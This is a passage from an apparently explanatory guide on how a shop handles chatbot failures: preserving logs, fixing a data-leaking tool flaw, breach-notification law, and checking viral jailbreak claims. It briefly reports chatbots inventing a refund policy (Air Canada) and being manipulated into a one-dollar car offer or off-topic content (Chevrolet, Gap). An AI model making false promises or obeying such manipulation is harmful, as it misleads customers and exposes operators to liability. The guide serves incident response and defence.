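3. **Preserve the logs.** They copy the logs, stop automatic deletion and note which versions of the model, prompt and code were running. This has to happen before any repair, because a new release can overwrite the evidence.
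4. **Tell affected customers.** They search for lookups in which the order belonged to someone other than the signed-in customer. The message to those people should explain what the bot revealed and when. It should contain no links, since fraudsters may soon send imitations.
5. **Fix the cause.** Here, a developer has let the model supply the customer number, so the repair belongs in the server's code. A new sentence in the system prompt would make the bug harder to reach but leave it in place.
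6. **Retest.** The failed case joins the test permanently. After a full test, staff turn the tools back on one at a time.

If nobody can tell what is going wrong, or the bot is spreading a harmful message, the shop should turn the model off and show the contact form instead. Customers then lose the bot for a while, as DPD's customers did in 2024.

An operator that buys its bot needs the supplier's help with most of these steps. McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the startup Sierra apologised to Gap after a "bad actor" got the retailer's bot to discuss sex toys and Nazi Germany. The contract should specify who can switch off a tool at night, who holds the logs and how quickly the operator can get them. Without those terms, Copperwick can't count on its supplier to respond, since four of the eight plugin vendors never replied when Kaya and colleagues reported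 the forgery flaw.

Complete logs also let an operator distinguish a customer misled by a bot's false promise from someone who manipulated the bot into making it. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a customer acting in good faith bought full-price tickets because of it. According to Fast Company, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the bot was a separate legal entity and held the company responsible for what its website told customers. In late 2023, a visitor told a Chevrolet dealer's bot to agree with everything and got it to offer a $76,000 car for one dollar.

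### Legal duties after a leak

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers companies that offer goods to people in the EU, wherever they are based. The version that took effect in 2018 gives a company 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and a higher threshold for notifying the regulator, so an operator should check which rule is in force.

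Every US state has its own law, and many cover only certain data, such as card numbers or account passwords. A stranger's delivery date might not trigger a duty under those laws, although it would count as personal data in the EU.

If a plugin vendor handles the chats, EU law requires the vendor to inform the operator of a breach, but the operator is still responsible for notifying the regulator. Copperwick should write down when it first had good reason to believe that data had leaked, because the deadline runs from then. It should ask a lawyer early, without waiting for the repair to be finished.

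### Checking a viral claim

An operator may first learn of a problem from a viral post, which may be fake. In April 2026, people claimed on LinkedIn and other sites that the McDonald's support bot would debug Python. One post advised people to stop paying for Claude because "McDonald's AI is FREE". Text generated by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, described the tests as real and put the story's views at 1.6 million.

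Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. An anonymous source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. Nobody has published the investigation.

The story kept spreading anyway. Pignati (2026), in *McDonald's Chatbot*, calls the incident "straightforward and repeatable" on a page marked as updated in October, six months after Fast Company's article. The page cites as its source for the incident a post on DEV Community, where programmers publish their own articles. Pignati works for NeuralTrust, which sells the kind of filter the page recommends. *McPROGRAMER McDonald's uveo AI chatbot za narudžbe, ljudi ga koriste za kodiranje*, an article on the Croatian news site 24sata, also treats the claim as fact and notes that its writer used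 AI. Both pages name Alcampo and Chipotle as the other victims and use the term "capability leak", so they probably draw on the same account and shouldn't count as two confirmations.

The McDonald's claim is probably false. The repeated image is better evidence of that than the denial, since companies have a reason to deny such stories. Chipotle denied a similar story that spring, but Wright later described software that used Chipotle's bot to write code.

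Someone outside the company can check a reported jailbreak by looking for the earliest post and counting separate examples, not reposts. Different answers to different requests from several people would be much stronger evidence than one widely shared image. Trying a harmless request unrelated to the company's business also helps, but a refusal proves little because the company may have changed the bot since the report. Even ten refusals are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

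The operator can do better by searching its logs for the text in the image. If the logs contain every reply from the period and that text isn't among them, the image is fake. If the text is there, the session will show how the user got it. Copperwick should finish that search before it denies anything in public.
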